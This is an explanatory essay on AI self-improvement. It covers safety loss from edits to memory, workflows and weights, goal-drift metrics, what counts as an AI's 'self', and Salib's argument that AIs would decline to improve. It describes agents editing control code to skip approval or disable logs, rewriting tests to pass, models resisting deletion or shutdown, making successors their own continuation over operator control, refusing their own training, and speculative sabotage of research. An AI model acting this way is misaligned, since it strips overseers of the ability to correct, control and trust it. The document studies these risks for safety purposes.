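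Deleting a bad tool is simple unless the agent has built other tools on top of it. It is better to stop the tool from entering the library, or from leaving it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines how an agent that has succeeded by unsafe means can save the method as a skill. Its remedy, SafeEvolve, blocks the spread of such skills, and one variant does so with little loss of usefulness.

### Control code

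Most of what applies to tools also applies to control code, but control code also contains the agent's limits. In the shop's coding agent, it caps the number of attempts, sets which commands need a person's approval, and keeps the log. An agent that could edit its own control code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine can, might raise the cap or skip the approval. It might also switch off the log, which people would need to find and undo those changes.

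A change can weaken an agent's safety without changing these limits. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve an agent's coding over 20 rounds. The agent's original workflow was a single step that wrote an answer, and AFlow replaced it with three independent attempts and a final step that chose among them. The agent's coding score rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the share of malware requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

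The agent may refuse less often because it makes three attempts at each request. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the final step prefers any code to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. The probability of that is 0.363³, or about 4.8%, which is close to the 5.6% observed. Attempts by one model at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck, but a model that refuses inconsistently will still refuse less often when it gets three chances to comply. Shao and colleagues also found that the final step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which in this case meant the more complete malware. Telling that step to avoid unsafe answers raised refusals only to 13.1%.

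### Weights

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, is an early template for systems that learn from their own work. A language model writes out its reasoning for many problems with known answers, and the method discards every attempt that reaches a wrong answer. For those problems, it gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. Training on the remaining reasoning produces a better model, which then works through the problems again.

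SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, leaves more of the process to the model. Given a passage of text, the model writes a "self-edit", which is a list of statements that follow from the passage or, in other experiments, a choice of training settings such as the learning rate. A program trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Self-edits that lead to better answers become examples for training the model to write further self-edits. After two rounds, accuracy on such questions reached 47.0%, compared with 32.7% for the original model and 46.3% when the larger GPT-4.1 wrote the training material. However, as the model learned more passages in sequence, it got worse at recalling the earlier ones.

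The most useful safety measurements are of Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, a Python interpreter checks them, and the model trains on solving them. Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after this training, and all four became less safe on every safety test. One of them, a coding model with seven billion weights, responded safely to 70.5% of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench before training and 63.5% after. The share of malware requests it refused fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, while its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

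Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the coding problems and solutions that the model had produced. They then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, much as STaR would. Safe answers on HarmBench fell further, to 52.25%. Checking that answers are right evidently does not protect behaviour that the answers never exercise, such as refusing. However, two of the four models were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and they answered about a third of the harmful requests unsafely from the start. A company's finished product might hold up better.

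SEAgent, which learns to operate desktop programs by practising on the tasks it fails, showed similar losses. In a test of risky computer use, it carried out unsafe actions in 39.5% of cases before training and 55.3% after. The original agent refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media, but the trained agent opened the editing program and began the task.

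Nobody can read such a change in the weights. A company that keeps a copy of the old weights can easily undo the change completely, but it is hard to remove only the new willingness to write malware and keep the gain in mathematics. In one Absolute Zero model, the share of safe answers had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%. Shao and colleagues tried to repair it with a short course of safety training, which raised the share to 62.75%.

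A reviewer can at least inspect the training data, but this has limits too. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In their stress test, they had instructed Claude to produce such data and let it practise against the screen. The data from Absolute Zero is in one way more troubling, because nobody was trying to hide anything and even a perfect screen would have found nothing to remove.

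### Whether the scaffold is safer to change

Three of these experiments used the same 160 malware requests, so their results are roughly comparable. The last column of the table shows the share of those requests that Shao and colleagues' systems refused before and after improving.

| Part | Can a person read the change? | How to undo it | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, in minutes | Restore the old text | Not tested |
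| Memory | Each entry, but there may be hundreds | Delete the entry, if someone can find it | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Tools | Yes, for a programmer | Delete the tool and anything built on it | Not tested |
| Control code | Yes, but the combined effect is hard to predict | Restore the old version, if the log survives | 36.3% → 5.6% |
| Weights | No | Restore the old weights and lose the gains | 31.3% → 0.6% and 32.5% → 5.0% |

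On this test, changing the scaffold was no safer than changing the weights. The rows cover different models with very different starting points, so we can't use them to tell which part is worst to change. But they show that an agent can lose much of its caution while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues saw this again when they changed two parts of the scaffold around one model, Qwen2.5-72B. The refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9% with a new memory, and from 36.3% to 5.6% with a new workflow.

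Das and colleagues compared changes to different parts of the scaffold. Safety failures occurred in 56% of the selected tests after changes to tools, 39% after changes to instructions and 37% after changes to memory. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since the figure for memory ranged from 19% with Grok 4.3 to 70% with Kimi K2.5. The researchers selected only tests in which the unchanged copies had no failures. Across every version of every test they tried, the changed agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. This is a fairer estimate of the difference, which is still substantial, although the search for failures shaped these tests too.

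*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the measures of Shao and colleagues in its own tests of memory and tools. Zhao and colleagues, working at about the same time with different agents and tests, reached a similar conclusion about memory. Their work independently supports the general finding, but it was not a replication of the original experiment.

As is commonly thought, an agent's notes are easier to repair than its weights. If an agent with 400 notes starts to behave badly, an engineer can switch off half of them, run the agent again, and narrow the search until one note remains. Das and colleagues point out that attributing a failure to a particular update requires comparing the agent with one that differs only in that update. An engineer can create this second agent by deleting a line if the update was a note, but would usually need a new training run if it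 changed the weights.

The view is much weaker on prevention. The trivia in the prompt, the procedures in the memory and the three attempts at an answer all looked harmless, and each would probably have passed a review. Being able to undo a change also doesn't help until somebody notices a problem, and scaffold changes tend to go unnoticed. A company trains new weights as a project, with staff and usually some tests before release, whereas an agent can add to its own memory a dozen times a day, separately for each customer, without anyone watching.

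### The Goal Drift Index

If people cannot judge a change by reading it, they have to measure what the system does afterwards. One proposal is the Goal Drift Index, from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*. It compares a system's current response with its first response to the same task and combines four kinds of difference:

GDI = 0.38 Δ_semantic + 0.12 Δ_lexical + 0.21 Δ_structural + 0.29 Δ_distributional

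The semantic term measures distance in meaning, using lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent each text. The lexical term compares how often each word occurs. The structural term covers layout, such as length and number of lines, and the distributional term compares a collection of recent responses with the early ones. Sahoo and colleagues used a small number of trial tasks, in which people had marked the responses that drifted, to set the weights of the four terms and the threshold of 0.44 above which the process should stop.

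They tried it on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering, with Qwen3 8B revising its answers for up to 20 rounds. Code quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on a scale up to 1, and the average drift index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. They conclude that the safeguards preserved alignment, but they did not test the model without them, so drift might have stayed low anyway. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled before the last round.

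More seriously, the index measures change in the text, not in the goal. In the Self-Refine example, a one-line formula replaces a slow program, so the text changes a lot but the goal stays the same. If the four differences were 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, the index would be about 0.47 and the process would stop. If the shop's agent "fixed" the tax bug by deleting the one line that charges tax, the differences might be 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02. The index would then be about 0.02, and the patch would go through.

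There is a hint of this in the experiment. On the truthfulness tasks, separate rule checks caught 170 violations, 91 of which were fabrications, while the index averaged 0.354. Sahoo and colleagues also say each round produces an improved model, but a round is only a new prompt asking for a better answer. That is within-task refinement, so the experiment did not test the index on a lasting change to any of the five parts.

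Shao and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons are cruder but closer to the purpose. For agents in use, they similarly recommend a fixed set of safety tests that runs automatically on every part the agent has modified, before the new version goes live. They also recommend a tested way to restore the last version that passed. For the shop, the tests might be a few dozen requests that the agent should refuse, such as refunding an order that nobody placed. These tests would have the same kind of gap as the shop's test suite.

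## What the word "self" refers to

A before-and-after comparison shows what a change did to a system, but not who or what brought the change about. The "self" in "self-improvement" is supposed to settle that, and people use it in at least three ways:

1. On the signal reading, the system produces the signal that drives the change. For example, the shop's coding agent attempts many repairs, and engineers train its model on the ones that pass the tests.
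2. On the editing reading, the system makes the change, as when the agent rewrites its own instructions.
3. On the identity reading, the thing improved is the same system that did the improving. An agent that builds a better agent to take its place may fail this condition even if it did all the work.

All three conditions hold when the coding agent fails at a repair, works out why, and adds a line to its own instructions. In most other cases, at least one is doubtful.

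### Supplying the data and making the edit

Ren and colleagues describe two modes of self-improvement that roughly match the signal and editing readings. In the indirect mode, an outside training procedure adjusts the weights using data from the agent's behaviour, such as records of attempts, evaluations or preferences. In the direct mode, the agent makes the change itself by editing a prompt, reorganising its memory, reconfiguring a tool or altering its control code.

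They link the indirect mode to weights and the direct mode to the scaffold, but this pairing doesn't always hold. GEPA changes only prompts, which are part of the scaffold, but an outer program decides which new prompts to keep, as in the indirect mode. SEAL is closer to the direct mode even though it changes weights, because the model writes its own training material.

The modes differ in where people can intervene. Somebody has to start an outside training procedure, and a company can inspect the data first or decide not to train. In the direct mode, the agent can edit itself during its ordinary work, so there is no separate step at which people can stop it unless the developers build one.

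In the indirect mode, Ren and colleagues let rules, reward models or other AI models help construct the signal, as long as the agent's own behaviour produces the underlying data. A company meets this condition if it records its chatbot's conversations, pays people to rate them, and trains the next version on the ratings. Companies have trained chatbots in much this way for years, so a law based on the signal reading would apply to ordinary product development.

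### Four hard cases

| Case | Does the system produce the signal? | Does it make the change? | Is the improver the thing improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model tunes an agent's prompt | Yes, if the stronger model works from the agent's own runs | No | No |
| A small model trains on a larger model's answers | No | No | No |
| One company's model rewrites an agent that runs on another's | Yes, if the rewriting draws on the agent's runs | No | Only if "the system" means the whole loop |
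| A model helps to train its successor | Often | In part | Only if the successor counts as the same system |

In the first case, the answer depends on whether the stronger model uses records of the coding agent's failed repairs to write the prompt. If it does, the agent has supplied the data. If the stronger model uses only its general knowledge of programming, the agent has contributed nothing, even though the two prompts could be identical.

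Engineers call the second case distillation, and it meets none of the conditions. A slight variant, on-policy distillation, meets at least one, because the small model's own behaviour produces the data. The small model writes the answers and the larger one assesses them.

In the third case, neither model edits itself. But whoever runs the loop could replace the first company's model with another copy of the second company's, so that the same weights were on both sides. The process might go on much as before, so it would be odd for a safety rule to start applying only then. The split also hides the loop from both companies, because one sees a customer editing code and the other sees a customer running an agent.

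A model that helps train its successor may write training data, grade answers and repair the training program. But the successor has different weights, and perhaps a different design, even if the company keeps the product's name. Chen and colleagues describe automated AI research as improvement that compounds across systems rather than within one. They also acknowledge that their classification cannot record whether a series of improvements belongs to one continuously developing system.

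### Where the system's boundary lies

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2026) asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He argues that how we draw a system's boundary affects our understanding of what it can do, because something has to generate the signal for improvement and something has to change that signal. He compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. In his view, many agents with the same training make this worse because they bring too little variety.

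The comparison works only if nothing in the loop can reject the model's answers. In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter checks the answers and can reject them. If "self" means only the weights, the interpreter is outside help and the model does not improve by itself. If "self" also includes the interpreter, the loop is enclosed and the model still improves. Salvaggio accepts that models improve where a program can check the answers. He doubts that this extends to research, and cites an experiment in which agents did not recognise that an approach had failed and that they should start again.

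Almost anything counts as self-improving if the "self" is defined broadly enough. Any company that trains its staff would qualify. EURISKO improved itself only in part, because it relied on its user, Lenat, to weed out bad rules, but if Lenat is counted as part of the system, then the system improved itself entirely.

### Salib's argument that AI systems would decline to improve

The usual account of AI risk assumes that a capable system would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most systems able to do so would have very good reasons not to. (Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, treats words such as "fear" as metaphors. The system only has to act as if it had such states.) His argument has five premises:

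1. Ability and goals vary independently, so a more capable system could have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, so an improved version with different goals would threaten the original.
3. An AI system cannot reliably give an improved version its own goals, just as people cannot reliably give theirs to an AI system.
4. A system able to improve itself will probably recognise this danger before it can solve the problem in premise 3.
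5. Systems in this position could cooperate to hold off improvement.

He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume, even once it is technically possible.

Much of the paper defends premise 3. Suppose an AI system was rewarded in training for making paper clips. It then builds a more capable system and gives it the same reward rule. If the rule counts only the clips that each system makes itself, the original has created a competitor. The original could instead use a single shared score for both systems, but a system does not necessarily pursue the score used to train it. Salib cites a program that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a game where keys were always scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

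The original paper-clip system might similarly have come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same score, came to value casting it. The successor would make more clips but still fail by the original's standard. The original also could not copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal would be spread over billions of weights that it cannot interpret.

For premise 4, Salib ranks three abilities by difficulty. The easiest is recognising the danger, which requires a system to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. Deliberate self-improvement requires the same understanding plus advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment, which here means making the improved version share the original system's goals, is harder still, because most ways of making a capable system don't produce an aligned one. He therefore predicts that progress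 will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence the outcome. For premise 5, he suggests that AI systems could show each other their code, and that at first there would be few of them.

The ranking fits poorly with the systems people have built so far. AFlow found better workflows and GEPA found better prompts without any sign that they understood themselves as having goals. Salib answers that tools people use to improve AI are a serious danger but are not "self-improving" in his sense. His conclusion therefore covers only systems that consider improving themselves as a means to a goal, which excludes most of what researchers now call self-improvement.

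Uncertainty about the improved version's goals is also a cost that a large enough gain can outweigh. Let p be the probability that the improved version shares the original's goals, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it does not. In these terms, which are not Salib's, building the improved version is worthwhile when

pG > (1 − p)L

If L is 20 times G, the system should decline when p is 0.9, because the expected gain of 0.9G is less than the expected loss of 2G. It should go ahead when p is 0.99, because the expected gain is then 0.99G and the expected loss only 0.2G. The argument therefore has to show that the risk is high enough for the size of the loss, not just that the system cannot be sure.

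### Objections

Many improvements hardly resemble building a successor. For example, a system could add a calculator, save a useful note or move to faster processors, testing itself after each step and keeping a backup. Salib replies that he is concerned with whether the system's goals survive, not with whether the edited system still counts as the original. He considers faster hardware relatively low-risk, though a large increase in speed might still change a system's priorities. Even an exact copy can be a risk, because if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", the copy's "I" refers to the copy, which makes it a rival to the original.

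On the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, petersalib conceded that some changes carry less risk but thought them less likely to transform a system's abilities. He added that a version whose goals had shifted would have reason to keep the new goals instead of restoring the backup. That matters only if the changed version controls the backup, since a separate program could restore the old version regardless.

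The risk of changing a system's goals can also add up over many small edits. If each edit has an independent 99% chance of preserving the goals, a hundred edits have about a 37% chance of preserving them (0.99¹⁰⁰). The experiments on memory and workflows showed a similar drift in behaviour, though not necessarily in goals.

Another objection is that a system may not care whether it continues to exist. Salib accepts that a system might gladly give way to a successor that perfectly shared its priorities. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes an imagined system like this, whose goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge. The system is open about its limitations and supports a more capable successor if that would serve the goal better. But it may still resist a shutdown that would damage the goal, and it would have the same reason to resist a successor with a different goal. Indifference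 to survival therefore defeats only the part of the argument that depends on a desire to survive. The rest fails only for systems without lasting goals, such as a coding agent whose only goal is to fix the current bug.

The strongest practical objection is that people may order the improvement anyway. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib said that the leading companies were deliberately building systems to help with AI research. A reluctant system would then make a difference only by refusing or resisting.

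In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in simulated work at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes declined to take part in their own training. They said such work needed human approval and oversight, a reason quite different from Salib's. They also objected to some research aimed at reducing self-preservation, which is closer to his argument. However, the overall refusal rate was about the same whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself or another one, and GPT-5 showed no similar refusals. In later tests, described in UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused safety research.

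Developers could try to make systems reluctant to create successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a system that would refuse to help create a successor unless the successor kept certain guarantees. Preserving this behavior over many generations would probably be extremely difficult. It would also be risky, because people may need to change a system's goals to prevent accidents, and the mechanism would be designed to make such changes harder.

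Reluctance could itself be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a self-preserving system may act against people if it expects a new version to replace it, even when it is unsure of success. Salib suggests that AI systems might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code to stop people from building a superintelligence that would destroy them. A company that found such bugs could not easily tell whether the sabotage was hostile. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their tests.

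### What a model counts as itself

Salib's argument applies to some readings of "self" more than others. It barely applies to the signal reading, because a model doesn't decide anything about its improvement when engineers collect its answers and train on them. Salib nevertheless described using one model's text to train the next as a possible form of self-improvement in the interview. The argument fits the editing reading best, where the system chooses whether to make the change. It applies equally when the system edits an agent that runs on another company's model, because a more capable rival is a threat regardless of who trained it.

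On the identity reading, the answer depends on what makes two systems the same. If a system is its goals, an improved version that keeps them is the same self and no threat, while one that loses them is a different system. If a system is its weights, any retraining produces a different system, even if the goals stay the same. If a system is a family of models, a successor in that family is still the same system, even if it has new goals. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the boundary of a self can be drawn coherently in many ways, including around a running instance, a model or a persona.

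In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether models behave differently depending on what they take "I" to refer to. They trained copies of five open models to identify "I" with one of five things: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 questions and answers that described what "I" refers to and when it ends, without expressing any wish or value judgement. The models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. But they approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over, compared with 18% when the replacement was unrelated.

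In another scenario, the model had developed a more capable successor and had to choose how to configure it. The original models chose a successor that followed the operator in 96% of cases. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46% of cases, and made the successor their own continuation in 43% to 48%. Models that identified with their weights or running instance made the successor their own continuation in only 10% or 11% of cases.

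Many of the models readily extended themselves into a successor, which is consistent with Salib's argument. The scenario let the model decide what the successor would be like, which removes the uncertainty in premise 3, and without that uncertainty the argument predicts no reluctance. The scenario also didn't offer the option of not building a successor. The results do suggest that a model's idea of itself can affect whether it follows an operator's instructions about the next model. However, they come from choices in short written scenarios, with one training run for each version, and no model built anything.

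### What to monitor

A company that wants to watch for self-improvement must decide what to monitor. Monitoring a model's weights detects retraining but misses changes to notes, tools and control code. Monitoring the whole agent detects both kinds of change. But the record may end when a successor replaces the agent, and in the loop with two companies' models, it shows the edits to the agent but not the system that makes them.

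Some risks come from groups of agents. Salib points out that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways that diverge from their members' goals. He also warns that people could simulate superintelligence by letting millions of human-level copies coordinate freely. UK AISI notes that one model could take over work that another had begun, including any misaligned steps, so a monitor would need to follow the work from one agent to the next.

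It is hard to say where such a group ends. *Models differ in identity propensities* includes the "collective" of all instances running at the same time as one candidate boundary in its experiments. Monitoring based on that boundary would cover thousands of unrelated customers' agents but leave out the other company's model in a mixed loop.

An organisation is the obvious party to hold responsible for successor systems, because it outlasts its models, controls their computing power and can answer to a regulator. But an organisation that supplies a model may know little about the loops its customers build with it.

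The most workable arrangement is probably to test the agent, keep a log of the whole loop, and hold responsible whoever can apply or stop a change. If the shop connects one company's model to an agent running on another's, the shop would be responsible. Its log would record which system supplied the data for each change, which one proposed it, what approved it and which version received it. An inspector could then trace a harmful change without first deciding whether the loop had improved "itself". A small shop might not keep such a log, though, and would have little established practice to follow. Chen and colleagues found that the most neglected area in the field was measuring self-improvement well enough for governance.

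## Fixed goals and open-ended self-modification

A log can record who proposed and approved each change, but calling a change an improvement requires a standard of what is better. For the shop's coding agent, the standard is the test suite. If the agent goes from passing 18 of the 20 tests to passing all of them, it has improved by that standard. But if it got there by rewriting the two tests it kept failing, the higher score is not evidence that its repairs are better.

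Chen and colleagues organize their survey around this difference. In bounded self-improvement, which they call "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended self-modification, which they call "open-ended recursive self-improvement", the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, and no external standard stays fixed. They describe bounded processes as convergent and open-ended ones as divergent in principle.

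"Fixed" and "external" are separate conditions, and an evaluator can meet one without the other. If a programmer adds a test every week and the agent cannot change the tests, the evaluator is external but not fixed. A frozen copy of the agent's own model is fixed but not external, since it would probably share the agent's blind spots as a judge. For safety, whether the agent can alter its evaluator matters more than whether the evaluator changes, so the agent is still bounded when the programmer adds tests. It is less clear whether the agent is still bounded when the programmer deletes a test because the agent reported it as unreliable.

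### Open-endedness for an observer

"Open-ended" also has a quite different meaning, which concerns what a system produces. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its results both novel and learnable. The observer sees a series of results and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the result at time T after seeing the results up to time t, and let E be the average over chance. The results are novel if

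for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. They are learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the past always helps. A television showing random noise fails the test of novelty, because a viewer soon learns that it is noise and has nothing more to learn. A television that jumps to an unrelated channel every few minutes keeps surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels are no guide to the next.

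AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, is open-ended by this definition. During training it kept producing versions with moves that experts found surprising. People who studied its games played better against it, but later versions still beat them. AlphaGo was nevertheless bounded in Chen and colleagues' sense, because it could not change the rules that determined who won. A system could also change its own criteria without producing anything new. The shop's agent would do this if it rewrote its tests until an empty patch passed, and then submitted empty patches forever.

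Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. For example, in one simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, an agent's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. The observer also has to fix the measure of error in advance, without knowledge of the system, or almost anything could count as open-ended.

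The two definitions also lead to different safety worries. Hughes and colleagues worry that people may stop understanding what a system produces, and so be unable to oversee it. The system would then stop being open-ended for human observers, because they could no longer learn from its results. Hughes and colleagues add that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective that a designer could correct. AlphaGo has one, so the lack of a correctable objective is worst for systems that are open-ended in both senses.

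### From proof checkers to the model's own opinion

Evaluators also differ in how much a good score is worth. Chen and colleagues put them in order, from the most reliable to the least:

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | Covers only what someone has stated formally |
| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Wrong answers can pass |
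| Learned judge | A model that grades answers | Only as good as the judge, and a target for tricks |
| Intrinsic signal | The model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | The easiest of all to game |

Chen and colleagues observe that systems have improved most where the evaluator was strongest. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that evolve programs and score them automatically, found new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms using evaluators from the top two rows. For the bottom row, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which models criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round restarted the process.

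Chen and colleagues describe this link as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. It may partly reflect what researchers choose to study, since Chen and colleagues suggest that checkers that need few resources attract research by making experiments faster. A strong evaluator also isn't enough to sustain improvement. They cite a study in which models were trained to write code with a genuine pass-or-fail reward, and the success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes nearly to zero.

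Their survey also sorts systems by who checks the changes:

- With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change.
- With a human on the loop, an automatic evaluator supplies the signal, while people audit the results and decide what to release.
- In a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall into the middle group. One exception is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-weight model. Over four rounds and several weeks, it chose the data and settings, started the runs and decided what to keep without human involvement. The result came 8th out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

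A closed loop can still be bounded, as in A-Evolve-Training, where people had set the objective and the range of options the system could search. Conversely, a programmer could approve every edit the shop's agent made to its own tests, which would be open-ended self-modification with a human in the loop. Requiring human review would therefore not keep the evaluator fixed, though it would give somebody the chance to object.

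### Models that judge their own answers

The best-known attempt to do without an outside evaluator is self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from its own judgements. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

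1. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. The same model scored every answer out of five, using written criteria such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and training made the model more likely to write answers like the best and less likely to write answers like the worst.

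The starting model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. After one round of training on its own judgements it won 15.38%, and after two rounds 20.44%. It also became slightly better at judging, as its agreement with human rankings of paired answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. The examples of grading had helped far more, since agreement was 65.1% without them and 78.7% with them.

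The model's answers more than doubled in length, and judges tend to give longer answers better scores. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later versions' answers when they compared responses to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them. But the model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and its accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers did not test the model's safety or investigate whether it had learned to game its own scoring.

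Self-rewarding training is hard to place in Chen and colleagues' division. The written criteria stayed the same, but each round changed the weights of the model that applied them. The method seems closer to open-ended self-modification, because the model's judgements helped train the next judge and nothing in the loop checked that the new judge was better.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, investigated why the gains run out. The training in step 4 changes the weights according to the gradient

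∇L = −β (1 − σ(r̂)) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

where x is the request, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The bracket contains the difference between two directions, one that would make the preferred answer more likely and one that would do the same for the rejected answer. The terms in front only set the size of the step. As the model improves, even its worst answers get better and come to resemble its best. The two directions then nearly cancel, and training has almost no effect. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B over four rounds, the difference in score between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold.

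Their remedy uses the original model's answers as the rejected ones when they are worse, and answers from a temporary model one step ahead as the preferred ones when they are better. With about the same amount of computing, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 19.69% to 29.44%. But the model being trained still did all the scoring, so the method would reinforce a consistent mistake in its judgement as readily as a correct preference.

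*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) finds a different fault in self-rewarding, which never trains the judge directly. The paper's method also has the model grade its own judgements, and trains it on those grades. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), explains that this change was made because, if the judge stops improving, its feedback stops being useful and the model learns to exploit it. The two diagnoses can both be right, since the pairs can grow too similar while the judge also fails to improve.

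*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of such loops, but its reward is log π(y | x), the logarithm of the probability the model gives its own answer. Training on this reward makes the model favour answers that it already gave a high probability. The reward is an intrinsic signal from the bottom of the ordering, so the theory doesn't directly cover a model that writes out a judgement, as Yuan and colleagues' model did.

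### The generation-verification gap

Whether a model can learn from its own judgements depends on whether it is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average quality of a set of answers. The checker gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The gap is therefore how much the checker's filtering raises the average quality of the answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

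Suppose a model writes 100 answers to one problem and 40 are right. It then checks its answers and keeps 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of those 45, 30 are right, or 66.7%, so the gap between accuracy before and after filtering is 26.7 percentage points. If it had kept half of each kind, 20 of 50 would be right, which is still 40%. The gap would then be zero, and the model would have nothing to learn from its own filtering.

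The same example suggests why repeated rounds stop helping. Suppose training works perfectly, so the model now writes only the kinds of answer it kept, in the same proportions. If it judges answers the same way as before, it will keep everything it writes in the next round. The gap is then zero, although a third of the answers are still wrong.

Song and colleagues observed a similar levelling-off in tests on GSM8K with models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for all sizes. The models' answers also became less varied. The chance of getting at least one right answer rose when the models had a few attempts but fell when they had many. The researchers suggest that the models could not recognise rare correct answers, so self-training made them stop producing those answers.

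On trivia questions the gap was below one percentage point, presumably because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. The results on small Sudoku puzzles were more surprising, because checking a Sudoku is in principle much easier than solving one. Qwen2 72B solved 8.82% of the puzzles and had a gap of 16.99 points, so filtering brought its accuracy to about 26%. The three smaller models in the same family had gaps of almost exactly zero, which suggests that a task can be easy to check in theory and still be too hard for a particular model to check.

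Song and colleagues tested 2024 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so the sizes of the gaps will have changed. Another finding is likely to last longer. When they kept the checker the same and used stronger models to write the answers, the gap shrank because the remaining errors were harder to spot. A fixed checker therefore becomes less useful as the system it checks improves, even if nobody tries to deceive it.

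### How improvement loops fail

Chen and colleagues describe four ways these loops go wrong. In a self-confirming loop, the judge approves the writer's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Chen and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues on models rewarded partly for confidence, in which training over-rewarded confident mistakes. The same weakness makes models poor at correcting their reasoning without feedback, but in a self-confirming loop each round also trains the mistake into the weights.

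In model collapse, a model trained on generated text gradually loses whatever was rare in the original data. Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. Suppose, for example, that one order in 500 at the shop is a tax-exempt sale to a charity, and each new model is trained only on 1,000 orders generated by the previous one. The chance that none of the 1,000 is such a sale is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. If that happens, later models cannot recover these sales from the generated data. Even if their frequency stayed at one in 500 until then, the chance of losing them within ten rounds would be about 77%.

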